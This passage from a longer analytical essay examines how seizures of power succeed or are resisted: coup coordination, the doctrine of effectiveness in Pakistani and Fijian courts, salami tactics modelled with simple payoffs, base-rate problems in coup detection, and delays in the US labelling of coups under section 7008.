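The Turkish plotters of 15 July 2016 hoped to use a general's credibility. According to Hale, they seized Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, at gunpoint shortly before 9 p.m. and asked him to sign a statement and read it on television. They seem to have believed that he sympathized with them. He refused, and the other commanders they had captured supported him. At 11:30 p.m. they instead forced a newsreader at the state broadcaster to read a proclamation, which claimed that the armed forces had taken over the state but named nobody.

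Singh told WNYC that this lacked credibility. If a general shows his face and says he is taking charge, viewers assume he would do so only if he expected to win.

By then Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım had already told a television station by telephone, at 11:05 p.m., that this was a "rising" and that the government would resist it. Soon after midnight President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom the plotters had failed to capture, gave a live interview on a smartphone that a CNN Türk anchor held up to the camera. He admitted that the chain of command had broken down, but said that the rebels were a minority and called people into the streets. Hale considers the interview almost certainly the turning point, because it showed that the rebels did not control the state. At 1:30 a.m. the commanders of the First Army, the navy and the special forces denounced the coup on television. By about 6 a.m., six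 and a half hours after the proclamation, tank crews in Istanbul were surrendering to the police.

Orbach thinks Turkey makes Singh's emphasis on broadcasting look dated. The rebels held a major station, but the country had too many channels for them to silence the rest. Orbach seems right about broadcasting, but this does less to weaken the idea that officers act on their expectations. A bigger problem for Singh is that the rebels never had the full support of the First Army, and Hale writes that they were almost certainly doomed without it. If so, the loyalists' broadcasts gave officers an accurate picture of the balance of forces, and a theory of coups as battles would have predicted the same result. Moscow is better evidence for Singh because the weaker side won there.

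Orbach also argues that Singh neglects belief. In February 1936, junior officers in Japan occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to lean toward them. But even the rebels regarded the emperor's authority as divine, so once he ordered the army to put the revolt down, no one important could support them. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, makes the related point that coups need a different analysis in countries where bloodless ones are routine than in countries where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy, as in Chile in 1973.

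These objections can be combined with Singh's theory. The emperor could coordinate everyone because of what they believed about him and because each officer knew the others believed it too. In Singh's view, King Juan Carlos of Spain defeated a coup in 1981 by opposing it on television in uniform. A parliament can also coordinate officers by voting against a self-coup within hours, as legislators did in Peru in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. An officer who hears of the vote learns which side is acting legally, and that his colleagues know it too.

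### Kelsen and the successful revolution

Judges have to say what the law is after a revolution, and some have relied on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. He held that every legal rule gets its validity from a higher rule. A parking fine is valid because a bylaw authorizes it, the bylaw because of a statute, and the statute because of the constitution. The chain has to stop somewhere, and Kelsen thought it stopped at an assumption, which he called the basic norm, that people ought to obey the constitution.

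In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen considers a group that overthrows a monarchy by force and sets up a republic. If people generally behave as the new order requires, anyone describing the country's law has to assume a new basic norm that authorizes the republic. Old statutes may stay in use, but their validity now comes from the new order. If the attempt fails, the same acts are treason under the old law. Lawyers call this the doctrine of effectiveness. For Kelsen, as for Singh, whether a revolution succeeds is a matter of how a large number of people behave.

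Pakistan's Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *State v. Dosso*. On 7 October 1958, President Iskander Mirza abrogated the constitution and put General Ayub Khan in charge of martial law. The court was then considering the case of a man named Dosso. A council of elders had convicted him of murder under a colonial regulation, and he relied on the constitution's guarantee of equality before the law. On 27 October, 20 days after the coup, Chief Justice Muhammad Munir cited Kelsen and pronounced the new order effective. He held that a successful coup was a recognized legal method of changing a constitution, so the guarantee no longer applied. That night, Ayub Khan forced Mirza out of office.

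Judges in London were more reluctant to accept the break by Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in November 1965. In July 1968, after that government had run the country for more than two and a half years, the Privy Council, the colony's final court of appeal, still refused to recognize it as lawful because Britain was trying to regain control and might succeed. Within two months, Rhodesia's own judges decided that Britain would fail and recognized the government. The doctrine sets no waiting period, so a judge who applies it has to predict whether the old order will return.

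Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in April 1972, in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab*. The case concerned detentions under the martial law of General Yahya Khan, who had taken power in 1969. Chief Justice Hamoodur Rahman held that Munir had misused Kelsen's theory, which explains what makes a legal system valid but does not tell a court whom to recognize. The court called Yahya Khan a usurper but upheld some of his government's acts out of necessity, to keep ordinary life from falling into legal chaos.

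Yahya Khan had resigned four months before Pakistan's Supreme Court condemned his seizure of power. When General Zia ul-Haq seized power in July 1977, the court upheld his takeover that November, this time on grounds of necessity. In 2000 it also upheld General Pervez Musharraf's takeover on those grounds, after he had required judges to swear a new oath and several, including the chief justice, had refused and lost their seats. Across these four cases, the court upheld every takeover whose results were still in place and condemned only the one whose leader had already left power.

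### Do courts only record who governs?

The obvious objection to the doctrine is that it treats a plotter as the lawful government rather than a traitor simply because he succeeded. His legal position even improves the more thoroughly he represses his opponents, because fewer people are left to show that the old order still has support.

Defenders of such rulings reply that courts only record who governs. Munir had no army to enforce a ruling against Ayub Khan, so one would probably not have removed him. People also need to know whether their marriages, contracts and court judgments are valid, whoever holds power.

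*Asma Jilani* answers the point about marriages and contracts well. A court can uphold a regime's everyday acts without accepting its right to rule. The claim that courts merely record a takeover is even weaker, because other people act on what judges decide. Suppose an official has officer A's payoffs and thinks her colleagues are equally likely to obey the new government or refuse. She stays loyal to the old one. If she then hears that the Supreme Court has upheld the takeover, and her estimate that the others will obey rises to 0.7, she obeys too, so the court has helped cause the obedience it claims to observe. This effect is largest early on, when people are least certain, which is also when judges have the least evidence that the new order is effective.

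Fiji's Court of Appeal raised the standard of proof for a regime that claims to have replaced a constitution. In May 2000, gunmen took the elected government hostage, and the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, declared the constitution abrogated. He later handed power to a civilian interim government under Laisenia Qarase. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer, sued. In *Republic of Fiji v. Prasad*, on 1 March 2001, the court held that such a regime must prove that it is firmly in control with no rival, and that the people have accepted it, which means more than submitting out of fear. The interim government could not prove this, so the court ruled that the constitution was still in force.

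The ruling restored the constitution, and the country held elections about six months later. But the president dissolved parliament instead of recalling it, so the ousted prime minister never returned to office, and Qarase stayed on as caretaker and won the election.

In December 2006, Bainimarama overthrew Qarase, who challenged the takeover in court. On 9 April 2009, 28 months after the coup, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Qarase v. Bainimarama* that the takeover had been unlawful and advised the president to appoint an independent caretaker prime minister until an election. The next day, the president announced that he had abrogated the constitution and dismissed every judge. A day later, he reappointed Bainimarama as prime minister.

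The judges' ruling on 9 April 2009 answered a question about law, even though it did not match who actually governed Fiji. They had good reason to think their answer might matter, since a ruling had mattered in 2001. The outcome was different in 2009, most likely because the 2001 regime was a civilian cabinet that wanted to be seen as lawful, while in 2009 the man who stood to lose office also commanded the army. Rulers also don't need a court to give them a legal foundation, because they can adopt a new constitution. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Coups and Constitutional Change*, find a 42% chance that a new constitution follows a successful coup.

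A judge is in much the same position as officer A, though she has months to decide and he has hours. Her ruling takes effect only if police officers and clerks carry it out, and each of them is watching the others. Officers have usually chosen by the time a case reaches her, and she takes their choices as evidence that the new order is effective. In Fiji, the soldiers and most officials went on obeying Bainimarama after the ruling, and he won the next election, in September 2014.

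## Small steps that each stay below the threshold for a response

Power can change hands through salami tactics, a series of gains that are each too small to provoke a response. Fiji's 2006 coup, by contrast, was a single event that everyone in the country knew about. Officers, judges and voters who would resist a coup may decide that no single small step is worth resisting.

### Hungary, 1945–49

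In Hungary's free election of 1945, the Communists won 17% of the vote and the democratic Smallholders Party won 56.5%. Less than four years later, the Communists held an election in which only candidates they had approved could stand. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, later explained their method in a party journal, and TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics* reported his account in April 1952. The party had asked for "a little more each day, like cutting up a salami". For example, it first requested state control of the banks, and later the nationalization of only three big ones. It left the Catholic church alone until it had dealt with the Protestants.

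The Hungarian Communists removed their rivals in the same way. On 7 March 1946, a bloc of left-wing parties held a mass demonstration in Budapest against "enemies of the people" in the governing coalition. Five days later, the Smallholders expelled 20 of their own deputies, hoping to pacify the bloc. The Orange Files' *The Second Hungarian Republic (1946–1949)* treats this expulsion as the first slice. Aspects of History's *Mátyás Rákosi* describes the later ones. In 1947, the Communists broke the Smallholders with false accusations, and Soviet troops kidnapped the Smallholders' chief secretary. In 1948, the Social Democrats voted to merge with the Communists.

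Rákosi probably made the campaign sound more deliberate than it was, since Soviet policy was hardening and Communists took over other occupied countries in much the same way. The campaign was also visible at the time. Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces a June 1947 magazine report with the line "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". Hungarians could see what was happening, but resisting would have meant confronting the Soviet army.

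### Why every commitment has a threshold

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, wades about, and is soon swimming out of sight. Each step differs only slightly from what his parents have just allowed.

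Schelling argued that most commitments are vague in their details. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken foreign soldiers wander across its border, so some violations are too small to trigger its commitment. The response threshold is the size of violation at which a government, court or legislature finds it worthwhile to act. An adversary can look for this threshold by probing. For example, he can stop a convoy, then call it a mistake if anyone objects or treat it as a precedent if nobody does.

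*Credible Commitments* imagines the Soviets taking West Berlin in small steps during the Cold War. They move a division up to the border after some clashes, close the corridor to West Berlin, and then have the East Germans offer to supply the city. Each move has an innocent explanation, and Western governments are still debating whether this counts as an invasion when they lose the city.

### Ten steps

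Suppose a challenger plans ten steps, and the defender loses 8 units of value from each. A response would always stop the challenger, but the defender would lose 30 units by responding. A defender who considers each step alone compares 8 with 30 and does nothing each time. It loses 80 units in total, although it would have accepted a loss of 30 to prevent that.

If a response can undo all the steps taken so far, the defender should add up its losses. After four steps it has lost 32, which is above its threshold of 30, so it responds. A challenger who expects this stops after three steps and keeps 24.

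If a response can block only the current step and later ones, the defender has to look ahead instead. At the seventh step, four steps worth 32 in total are still at stake, and a response is just worthwhile. At the eighth, only 24 is at stake, and it no longer is. A defender who waits until the pattern is undeniable may therefore wait past the point where a response is worthwhile.

Looking ahead requires some idea of what the challenger intends. At the first step, let $s$ be the chance that the challenger means to take all ten, and suppose that otherwise it will stop at one. Responding then saves $8 + 72s$ on average, so it is worthwhile if

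$$8 + 72s > 30, \quad \text{that is, if } s > 0.31.$$

The challenger can keep going by persuading the defender that $s$ is below 31%, which is why challengers so often promise that each step is the last.

The defender could also commit in advance to respond to every step. If the challenger believes this, it never starts, and the defender loses nothing. But once a step has happened, the defender would have to give up 30 to save 8, so the challenger has good reason to doubt the commitment. Keeping it would make sense only if breaking it made the defender lose at least another 22, perhaps in reputation or votes. The defender would also have to respond to accidents, and responding to three of them would lose it 90, more than it would lose to the whole campaign it was trying to prevent.

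### Maass's conditions

In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass built a formal model of the tactic. In the model, the defender makes the same comparison as the owner of a seized island, but also counts the later losses it fears. From this and the challenger's calculation, Maass derives five conditions that favor salami tactics: retaliation would be a heavy burden on the defender, reversal is unlikely, the step is a small burden on the challenger, the defender has little fear of further steps, and the challenger expects to gain more later. The tactic is most attractive when the challenger's plans are larger than the defender believes.

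His first case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810, President James Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt in West Florida. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the area a month later. In 1812, another of Madison's agents occupied Amelia Island with 70 Georgians and nine Floridians. Madison disavowed him but told Georgia's governor not to make the rebels give the territory back. American forces took Mobile in 1813, and in 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine, supposedly exceeding his orders. Spain was losing its colonies in South America and could not sustain a war, so it ceded Florida in 1819 in return for a firm border with Spanish Mexico. John Quincy Adams, who negotiated that border as secretary of state, told the American minister in Mexico six years later to ask about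 moving it.

Maass's second case is Russia's expansion into Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Russian forces in Georgia kept moving border fences at night after the war ended. In Crimea, Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions. Under the model, a challenger may accept punishment if the defender is unlikely to reverse the step. The Russian prime minister put the cost of sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia still held the peninsula.

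Maass chose both cases because they fit the setting of his model. They therefore show that salami tactics can work as he describes, but not how often they do. A fairer test would include challengers who met the five conditions but held back, which Maass leaves to later research.

### When each step is legal

A government with a majority can take small steps by passing laws. In *How to Save a Constitutional Democracy* (2018), the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq describe democracies eroding through many changes, each defensible on its own. Lowering the retirement age for judges, for example, may be a sensible reform or a way to replace half the bench. To identify erosion, they look for simultaneous decline in the quality of elections, in freedom of speech and association, and in the rule of law.

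Kim Lane Scheppele calls a state a "Frankenstate" when its government has stitched it together from rules that work well enough in other democracies. Her main example is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, who won a two-thirds parliamentary majority in 2010. A new election law replaced two-round contests in parliamentary districts with a single round, as in Britain, and parliament drew the new district boundaries itself, as many American state legislatures do. Each rule might have passed a review that compared it with foreign practice. In 2014, against a divided opposition, Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats with about 45% of the vote.

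The same majority also weakened the courts, the press and civil society (*The Anatomy of Backsliding*, Political Violence at a Glance). Opponents of such laws have to agree that there is an emergency before they can respond together. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) concludes from sixteen cases that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that people who are ready for violent takeovers have more difficulty with threats that look legal and democratic.

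### Why voters go along

Voters can remove a leader at the next election, at least during the early steps. In formal models, they may keep him for two main reasons, both of which can apply even when they understand what he is doing now.

*Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski 2023) models voters who value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader with a better one. At each election the incumbent can take a step that makes him more likely to stay in office even if voters reject him, and these advantages accumulate. The challenger may share the voters' views or be an extremist on the other side.

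*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model in which the harm to voters grows with the square of the distance between a politician's policies and what voters want. Suppose that distance is 0.4 for the incumbent and 1 for the challenger. The harm per term is then 0.16 under the incumbent and 1 under the challenger, so replacing the incumbent means an immediate loss of 0.84. If his latest step makes him 10 percentage points harder to remove, it harms voters by at most $0.1 \times 0.16 = 0.016$ per term, which would take more than 50 terms to add up to 0.84. Losing the power to remove him altogether could harm them by up to 0.16 per term, which would exceed 0.84 in six terms. Voters who look far enough ahead would therefore resist the whole program but accept each tenth of it. The calculation favors the incumbent by assuming that his policies stay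 the same once he is secure.

Luo and Przeworski find that democracy is safe when politicians are neither very appealing nor very unappealing to voters. Voters knowingly let a very appealing leader entrench himself, while a very unappealing leader does so because he expects to lose office otherwise.

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, assume instead that voters dislike power grabs but are unsure whom they are dealing with. The leader may be an ideologue who wants new powers only to change policy, or a closet autocrat who wants them for their own sake. Both propose a reform of size $\rho$, and voters then decide whether to keep him. With the payoffs that Grillo and colleagues give for an earlier version of the model, and if both types behave alike, voters keep him as long as

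$$\rho \le \frac{2\beta}{1+\alpha},$$

where $\beta$ is how much policy change voters themselves want and $\alpha$ is the chance that he is an autocrat. With $\beta = 0.4$, they tolerate a reform of up to 0.73 if $\alpha$ is 10%, and up to 0.5 if it is 60%. In one equilibrium, both types propose exactly the largest reform that voters will accept, so the proposal tells voters nothing about which type they have.

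This model has only one reform, so it explains the size of a step better than the number of steps. Another model in the same review, by William Howell and coauthors, covers repeated steps. A legislature or court lets an executive expand his authority because it may want him to have that authority in an emergency. If it then blocks his next request, he keeps the authority he has already gained and can ask for more from there.

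### Bright lines

A bright line is a rule so clear that anyone can tell when someone has crossed it, such as a ban on third terms. It helps people coordinate, much as a public broadcast does during a coup. It also shows a challenger how far he may go. Schelling points out that a threat to shoot someone if he takes another step works only with an assurance not to shoot if he stops.

The ten-step example roughly illustrates how much this matters. Suppose a response can undo everything, and the defender draws its line at the fourth step, the first at which acting is worthwhile. The challenger takes three steps and the defender loses 24, a real loss but much less than 80. A line at the first step would concede nothing, but the challenger might not believe the defender would enforce it. A more serious weakness is that a challenger may be able to move the line lawfully, as Evo Morales did with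 Bolivia's term limit.

Schelling suggests that a country unable to enforce every detail might gain from being occasionally unreasonable. If each step is worth 8 to the challenger, and a response takes away that 8 and imposes a further loss of 40, a one-in-six chance of a response is enough to make the step worthless. By responding at that rate, the defender would lose an average of 5 per step instead of 8. A government can perhaps behave this way toward a rival, but a court that struck down only one unlawful decree in six would be failing at its job.

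Maass would rather reduce what the defender loses by responding. If the defender could respond at a loss of 5, every step of 8 would be worth resisting, and the defender would not need to be unpredictable. Inside a state, an auditor's refusal to approve a payment may be that kind of response.

### Reviewing the steps together

Cumulative review means judging a new step together with the earlier ones. Courts find this hard because they usually decide one case about one law at a time. Scheppele has proposed a partial remedy for the European Union. The European Commission would bundle several violations by a member state into one case and ask the EU's court to rule on the pattern.

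A reviewer who looks for patterns will sometimes find one that isn't there, since an honest reformer with a large majority also passes many laws. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers the century from 1920, reports that democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down. If so, someone who predicts the end of democracy from a run of small abuses will usually be wrong, but may still be right to resist. In the ten-step example, a 31% chance of the full campaign was enough to justify resistance, and the historical frequency of breakdown could be higher than that while still below half.

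Warnings also become less credible if the people who give them stand to gain. In a model by Michael Miller that Grillo and colleagues describe, an opposition leader who calls voters into the streets may take office if they succeed, so she is tempted to raise false alarms. The temptation grows as voters become more willing to mobilize. An incumbent who expects false accusations anyway has less reason to behave well. This is a reason to give cumulative review to a body that cannot take over the power it oversees.

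### One large step instead

If the challenger took all ten steps at once, the defender would act, because it would lose 30 by stopping them and 80 by letting them stand. This is the argument for splitting up the steps, but single large steps can also work, as most of the self-coups in Chin and Wright's count did.

Splitting a campaign into small steps gives a challenger more chances to fail. If each of ten steps has a 2% chance of provoking a response that ends the campaign, he completes all ten with probability $0.98^{10}$, about 82%. At 5% per step, the figure falls to 60%. The campaign also takes years, during which he may lose an election or die. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, endorses Andrew Little and Anne Meng's finding that recent leaders have not entrenched themselves more effectively than earlier ones. But failure is also less damaging. A leader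 who meets resistance at the sixth step may keep the first five, whereas a leader whose coup fails may go to prison.

A faster response, however, does not help courts, legislatures or allies much against small steps. Even the faster court could save the audit office only if somebody thought the office's closure was worth a lawsuit. If nobody sues, the court never responds, and the challenger can take as long as he likes.

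A challenger can also combine the two methods, as Rákosi did. TIME reports that he openly acknowledged one exception to his salami tactics. The Communists took the whole secret police "from the first day of its existence" and refused to share it with their coalition partners. *Salami and Reparations* describes how they then used the Interior Ministry, which controlled the police, to "unmask" and remove the Smallholders' leaders.

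## Why a seizure of power is recognized and named late

Governments can be slow to name even a sudden seizure of power. Soldiers in Niger detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023 and declared that he was no longer in office. The United States, which had more than 1,000 troops in the country, announced that this was a military coup on 10 October, 76 days later.

People may be late to name a seizure of power for three reasons. They may not have seen the facts, perhaps because the only witnesses were the clerks who packed the files. They may know the facts but disagree about what they amount to. Or they may agree in private but not want to say so, because saying so would oblige them to act. In Niger the facts were public almost immediately and left little room for doubt, so most of the 76 days came from reluctance, and better intelligence would not have shortened the delay. The audit-office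 example left out reluctance, since it included no time for lawyers to withhold a conclusion they had already reached.

### What counts as a violation

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can survive resistance from some citizens but not from all of them. Citizens therefore have to resist together, which requires them to agree on which acts call for resistance.

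Suppose a country has two groups, A and B, neither strong enough to stop the ruler alone. A decree takes 3 from each group. A group that resists loses another 1, and both groups recover their 3 only if both resist. If A believes that B will resist with probability $r$, resisting gains A $3r - 1$ on average, so A resists if $r > 1/3$. When the constitution plainly forbids the decree, A can be fairly sure that B will see a violation too. When the decree cites an emergency clause that lawyers read in different ways, $r$ might be 0.2, and A stays quiet even though it is sure the decree is a violation. B may be reasoning the same way about A.

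The ruler can make agreement harder by taking 3 from A alone and giving 1 of the 3 to B. B would now lose by resisting, so it has a motive to call the decree lawful. Weingast thinks such asymmetries are difficult to resolve unless something coordinates the citizens. B has reason to help A only if it expects to be the next victim and to need A's support. If both groups think this way, the ruler expects them to resist any violation together, so it is in his own interest to respect the limits. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing.

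A written constitution helps where it sets clear limits. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that even informal punishments, such as refusing to cooperate with an offender, depend on a shared standard for what is punishable, and that this standard needs an institution that can state it clearly and openly. A court that declares a decree unlawful can therefore raise $r$.

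Weingast applies his theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) disputes the view that clever institutional design solved a coordination problem between rival elites. It credits the rise of agrarian capitalism, which produced elites whose income did not depend on the state's favor. The two explanations are partly compatible, because elites with an independent income have less to lose by resisting. If A lost only 0.3 by resisting, A would resist at any $r$ above 10%.

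### Rare events and false alarms

Anyone watching for power grabs also has to decide how much evidence is enough, which is hard because power grabs are so rare. *Towards an Anthropology of Coups* (Kaur, 2021) reports more than 200 coups in 95 countries over 75 years, an average of about one every 1,850 weeks per country. That total probably leaves out failed attempts, which have been about as common as successful ones, so one attempt every 1,000 weeks per country is a reasonable round figure.

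Suppose analysts watch all 95 countries for 20 years. That makes about 100,000 weeks, of which 100 contain an attempt. Their alarm goes off in 90% of the weeks with an attempt and in only 2% of the others. If $b$ is the base rate, $h$ the share of real attempts that set off the alarm and $f$ the share of ordinary weeks that do, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.0009}{0.0009 + 0.01998} \approx 0.043.$$

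An alarm that seems quite accurate is therefore wrong 22 out of every 23 times it goes off. The analysts could demand stronger evidence so that it goes off in only 0.1% of ordinary weeks, but it would then go off in only 60% of the weeks with an attempt.

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts detected, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Attempts missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 2,000 | about 100 |
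| Share of alarms that are real | 4% | 38% |

The strict alarm misses 30 more attempts and avoids about 1,900 false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed attempt does less than about 63 times the harm of a false alarm. An unopposed coup may well do more harm than 63 false alarms if each leads only to an embarrassing press release, but perhaps not if each leads to a round of wrongful arrests.

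Analysts can also wait for more evidence. With the sensitive alarm, one sign raises the probability of an attempt to 4%, a second independent sign of the same strength raises it to 67%, and a third to 99%. If the signs arrive a day apart, an analyst who wants to be 95% sure waits two days longer than one who acts on the first. In practice the wait is longer because signs are rarely independent. Two newspapers may be repeating the same rumor, for example.

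These numbers apply to ambiguous signs such as troop movements and rumors. A general who claims power on television removes most of the doubt. Self-coups and salami tactics are harder to detect because their early steps, such as dismissing an auditor, look like ordinary government business, and most such dismissals are not part of a seizure of power.

### January 6

Supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. People around the world watched it live, but scholars still disagreed over whether it was an attempted coup. Kaur, who had studied Fiji's coups, exchanged messages during the attack with colleagues in Brazil, Ethiopia and Britain who were determined to call it a coup. She long maintained that it was not one, because the armed forces took no part, but later decided that her idea of a coup had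 been too narrow.

*Forum*, a set of essays on whether the events of 6 January 2021 were a coup, lists 13 definitions of the term (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022). The oldest, from 1639, covers bold acts by princes themselves. Most of the modern ones require an attempt to remove the sitting executive, who on 6 January was Trump. According to the introduction, all of them do, but the definition from the Cline Center in Illinois also counts organized efforts to displace the authority of another branch of government. Stopping Congress from certifying an election could fit that wording. Monty and Donna Marshall, who maintain another list of coups, consider Trump's conduct after the election an "auto-coup" but do not count auto-coups as coups.

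In the same collection, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba argue that scholars cannot settle such disputes with a precise definition, because people use the word "coup" to express outrage at many kinds of violation. They would rather ask whether an act removes a leader or keeps one in power, and whether its methods at least appear constitutional. Erica De Bruin thinks precision still matters, because what scholars know about preventing coups comes from research on a narrow kind of event. A coup's success depends heavily on how military officers respond, but on 6 January much depended on Vice President Mike Pence, who refused to reject the election results.

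Disagreement over whether to call the storming of the Capitol a coup seems to have done little damage. Most news organizations had avoided the word, but in a poll soon afterwards only 8% of respondents supported the people who had stormed the building. In Weingast's model, citizens need to agree that an act is intolerable, but they don't need to agree on what to call it. The name matters more when a law attaches consequences to it.

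### Washington and the word "coup"

Section 7008 of the annual US foreign aid appropriations act bars most direct aid to a government if the military has deposed its "duly elected" head or played a decisive role in deposing him. The law does not define "duly elected" and sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has happened, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). Harrison (2023), in *Impacts of Section 7008, the ‘Coup Restriction’, on U.S. Policy in Niger*, stresses that the restriction applies as soon as the military has deposed an elected leader. Saying "coup" has no legal effect, but officials tend to avoid the word until they are ready to cut off the aid.

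The Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, on 3 July 2013. The African Union recognized a coup and suspended Egypt two days later, as Powell and colleagues recount. On 9 July the White House (2013) acknowledged that the coup label was "the elephant in the room" and said it would take time to evaluate the situation. About three and a half weeks after the removal, the administration concluded that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place. Jen Psaki, the State Department spokeswoman, said "We have determined we're not going to make a determination" at a briefing reproduced in *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday* (Wittes, 2013).

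A Council on Foreign Relations commentary argued that the statute has no exception for unpopular presidents and that the administration should have asked Congress for a waiver. Congress later passed a provision that let aid to Egypt continue, with conditions.

Officials have found other ways to avoid the restriction. In 2009 they treated the ouster in Honduras as a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", partly because the legislature and the courts had endorsed what the soldiers did. When soldiers ousted an earlier president of Niger in 2010, the State Department noted that he had extended his own rule, which suggested that he was no longer duly elected. The United States suspended aid in both cases anyway, but because it had not invoked section 7008, it could restart some programs at its discretion.

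Bazoum's overthrow in 2023 left much less room for such arguments. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. declares ouster of Niger's president a coup, suspends military aid* (2023) attributes the delay in declaring a coup to Niger's role in fighting jihadist groups in the Sahel. Harrison considers this only a partial explanation. Once section 7008 applies, the full restriction ends only when a democratically elected government takes office, which may take years. Officials therefore held back while they thought diplomacy might still restore Bazoum. The Hindu reported that a senior official gave a similar reason in October, saying the administration had exhausted every available way to preserve constitutional order.

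The United States took 76 days to call the takeover in Niger a coup, but it had paused nearly $200 million of aid on 5 August, ten days after the coup, according to its October statement, carried by allAfrica. A government normally names a seizure of power before it decides on and enforces a response, but it can act first if the response is provisional. The pause put pressure on the junta and still left Washington something to offer. It did not restore Bazoum to power, and in March 2024 the junta ended its military cooperation with the United States. The sanctions that West African governments quickly imposed did not restore him either, so an earlier American label might have changed little.

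According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, reversing a coup often requires quick and decisive action. Officials who keep their options open while hoping for a reversal are therefore waiting during the weeks when pressure is most likely to work.

In December 2022 Congress let the secretary of state waive the restriction for individual programs on grounds of national security. Congressional staff told Harrison that the waiver was meant partly to make the executive more responsive in labeling coups. Before the waiver existed, Washington took 26 days to label the January 2022 coup in Burkina Faso. But in Niger, an early test of the waiver, it took nearly three times as long.

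### Yearly scores

Organizations that rate the world's democracies don't give aid that they would have to cut off, so they have less reason to avoid naming a seizure of power. But they publish their ratings only once a year. Freedom House, an American organization, and V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, usually release theirs in February or March, covering the previous calendar year. A decree issued in January may therefore not affect a country's published score until 14 months later. The scores are useful for comparing countries over decades, but they come too late to warn of a seizure of power as it happens.

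The scores also depend heavily on expert judgment. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at objective indicators, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of global decline over the past decade. To explain the discrepancy, they suggest that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that the objective indicators miss, or that experts may have become stricter as news coverage of democratic decline grew. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, one of several replies, notes that Little and Meng lean toward the second explanation. Little and Meng concede that they cannot rule out major backsliding that only human judgment can detect.

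Other replies disagreed about the evidence. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) disputes Little and Meng's data and conclusions, and questions whether objective indicators should be the standard for judging experts. Freedom House, which had reported 17 years of global decline, answers that its ratings cover civil liberties as well as elections. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, its research director for strategy, Gorokhovskaia (2024), also disputes the suggestion that a media echo chamber has swayed its analysts. On the other side, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* maps observable indicators onto the experts' scores and finds no change in the average level of democracy, or at most a modest decline. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) say that everyone in the debate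 agrees that at least some countries are backsliding.

A dispute about the world average does not settle whether experts are right about any particular country. For reaction lag, the more important difference between expert ratings and indicators based on election results is timing. Experts can mark a country down in the next annual report for pressure on its judges, at the risk of a false alarm. An indicator based on election results does not change until the next election, which may be years away, and by then the incumbent may have secured the result.

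### Naming too early

Calling an event a coup can change people's minds about it, which is a reason to use the word carefully. Powell and colleagues describe survey experiments in Egypt, Tunisia and Algeria in which people were significantly less willing to support the military's removal of a president when the question called it a coup. But politicians use the word freely. Kaur notes that Dilma Rousseff, the former president of Brazil, called her own impeachment a coup, and that many Republicans said the same of the move to impeach Trump a week after the Capitol attack. People who have often heard the word when no coup took place will reasonably discount it the next time.

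Naming a coup that is not happening can also do direct harm. An incumbent may invent a plot to arrest his opponents. Even an honest government would do great damage if it made arrests whenever the sensitive alarm went off, since 22 of every 23 rounds of arrests would be mistakes. The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on the action the alarm will trigger. A 4% chance of a coup may be enough to justify ordering an agency to preserve its files, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but it is nowhere near enough to justify arresting ministers.

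Observers can also describe what has happened before they settle on a label. After the January 2022 coup in Burkina Faso, the US State Department spoke of the president's detention and called for a return to civilian government weeks before it used the word "coup". Similarly, an official ordered to lock the doors of parliament needs to know whether the order is lawful, but she can judge that without knowing whether political scientists will eventually count it as part of a self-coup.

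## Court orders that stop an action before it is finished

An official ordered to lock parliament's doors can refuse more easily if a judge has already declared the order unlawful. A full lawsuit may take years, so courts also grant interim relief, temporary orders that keep the situation unchanged until they decide the case. American judges sometimes grant it within hours. Higher courts can suspend it just as quickly, which is largely why work on a new White House ballroom continued for five months after a judge ordered it to stop.

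### From lawsuit to stay

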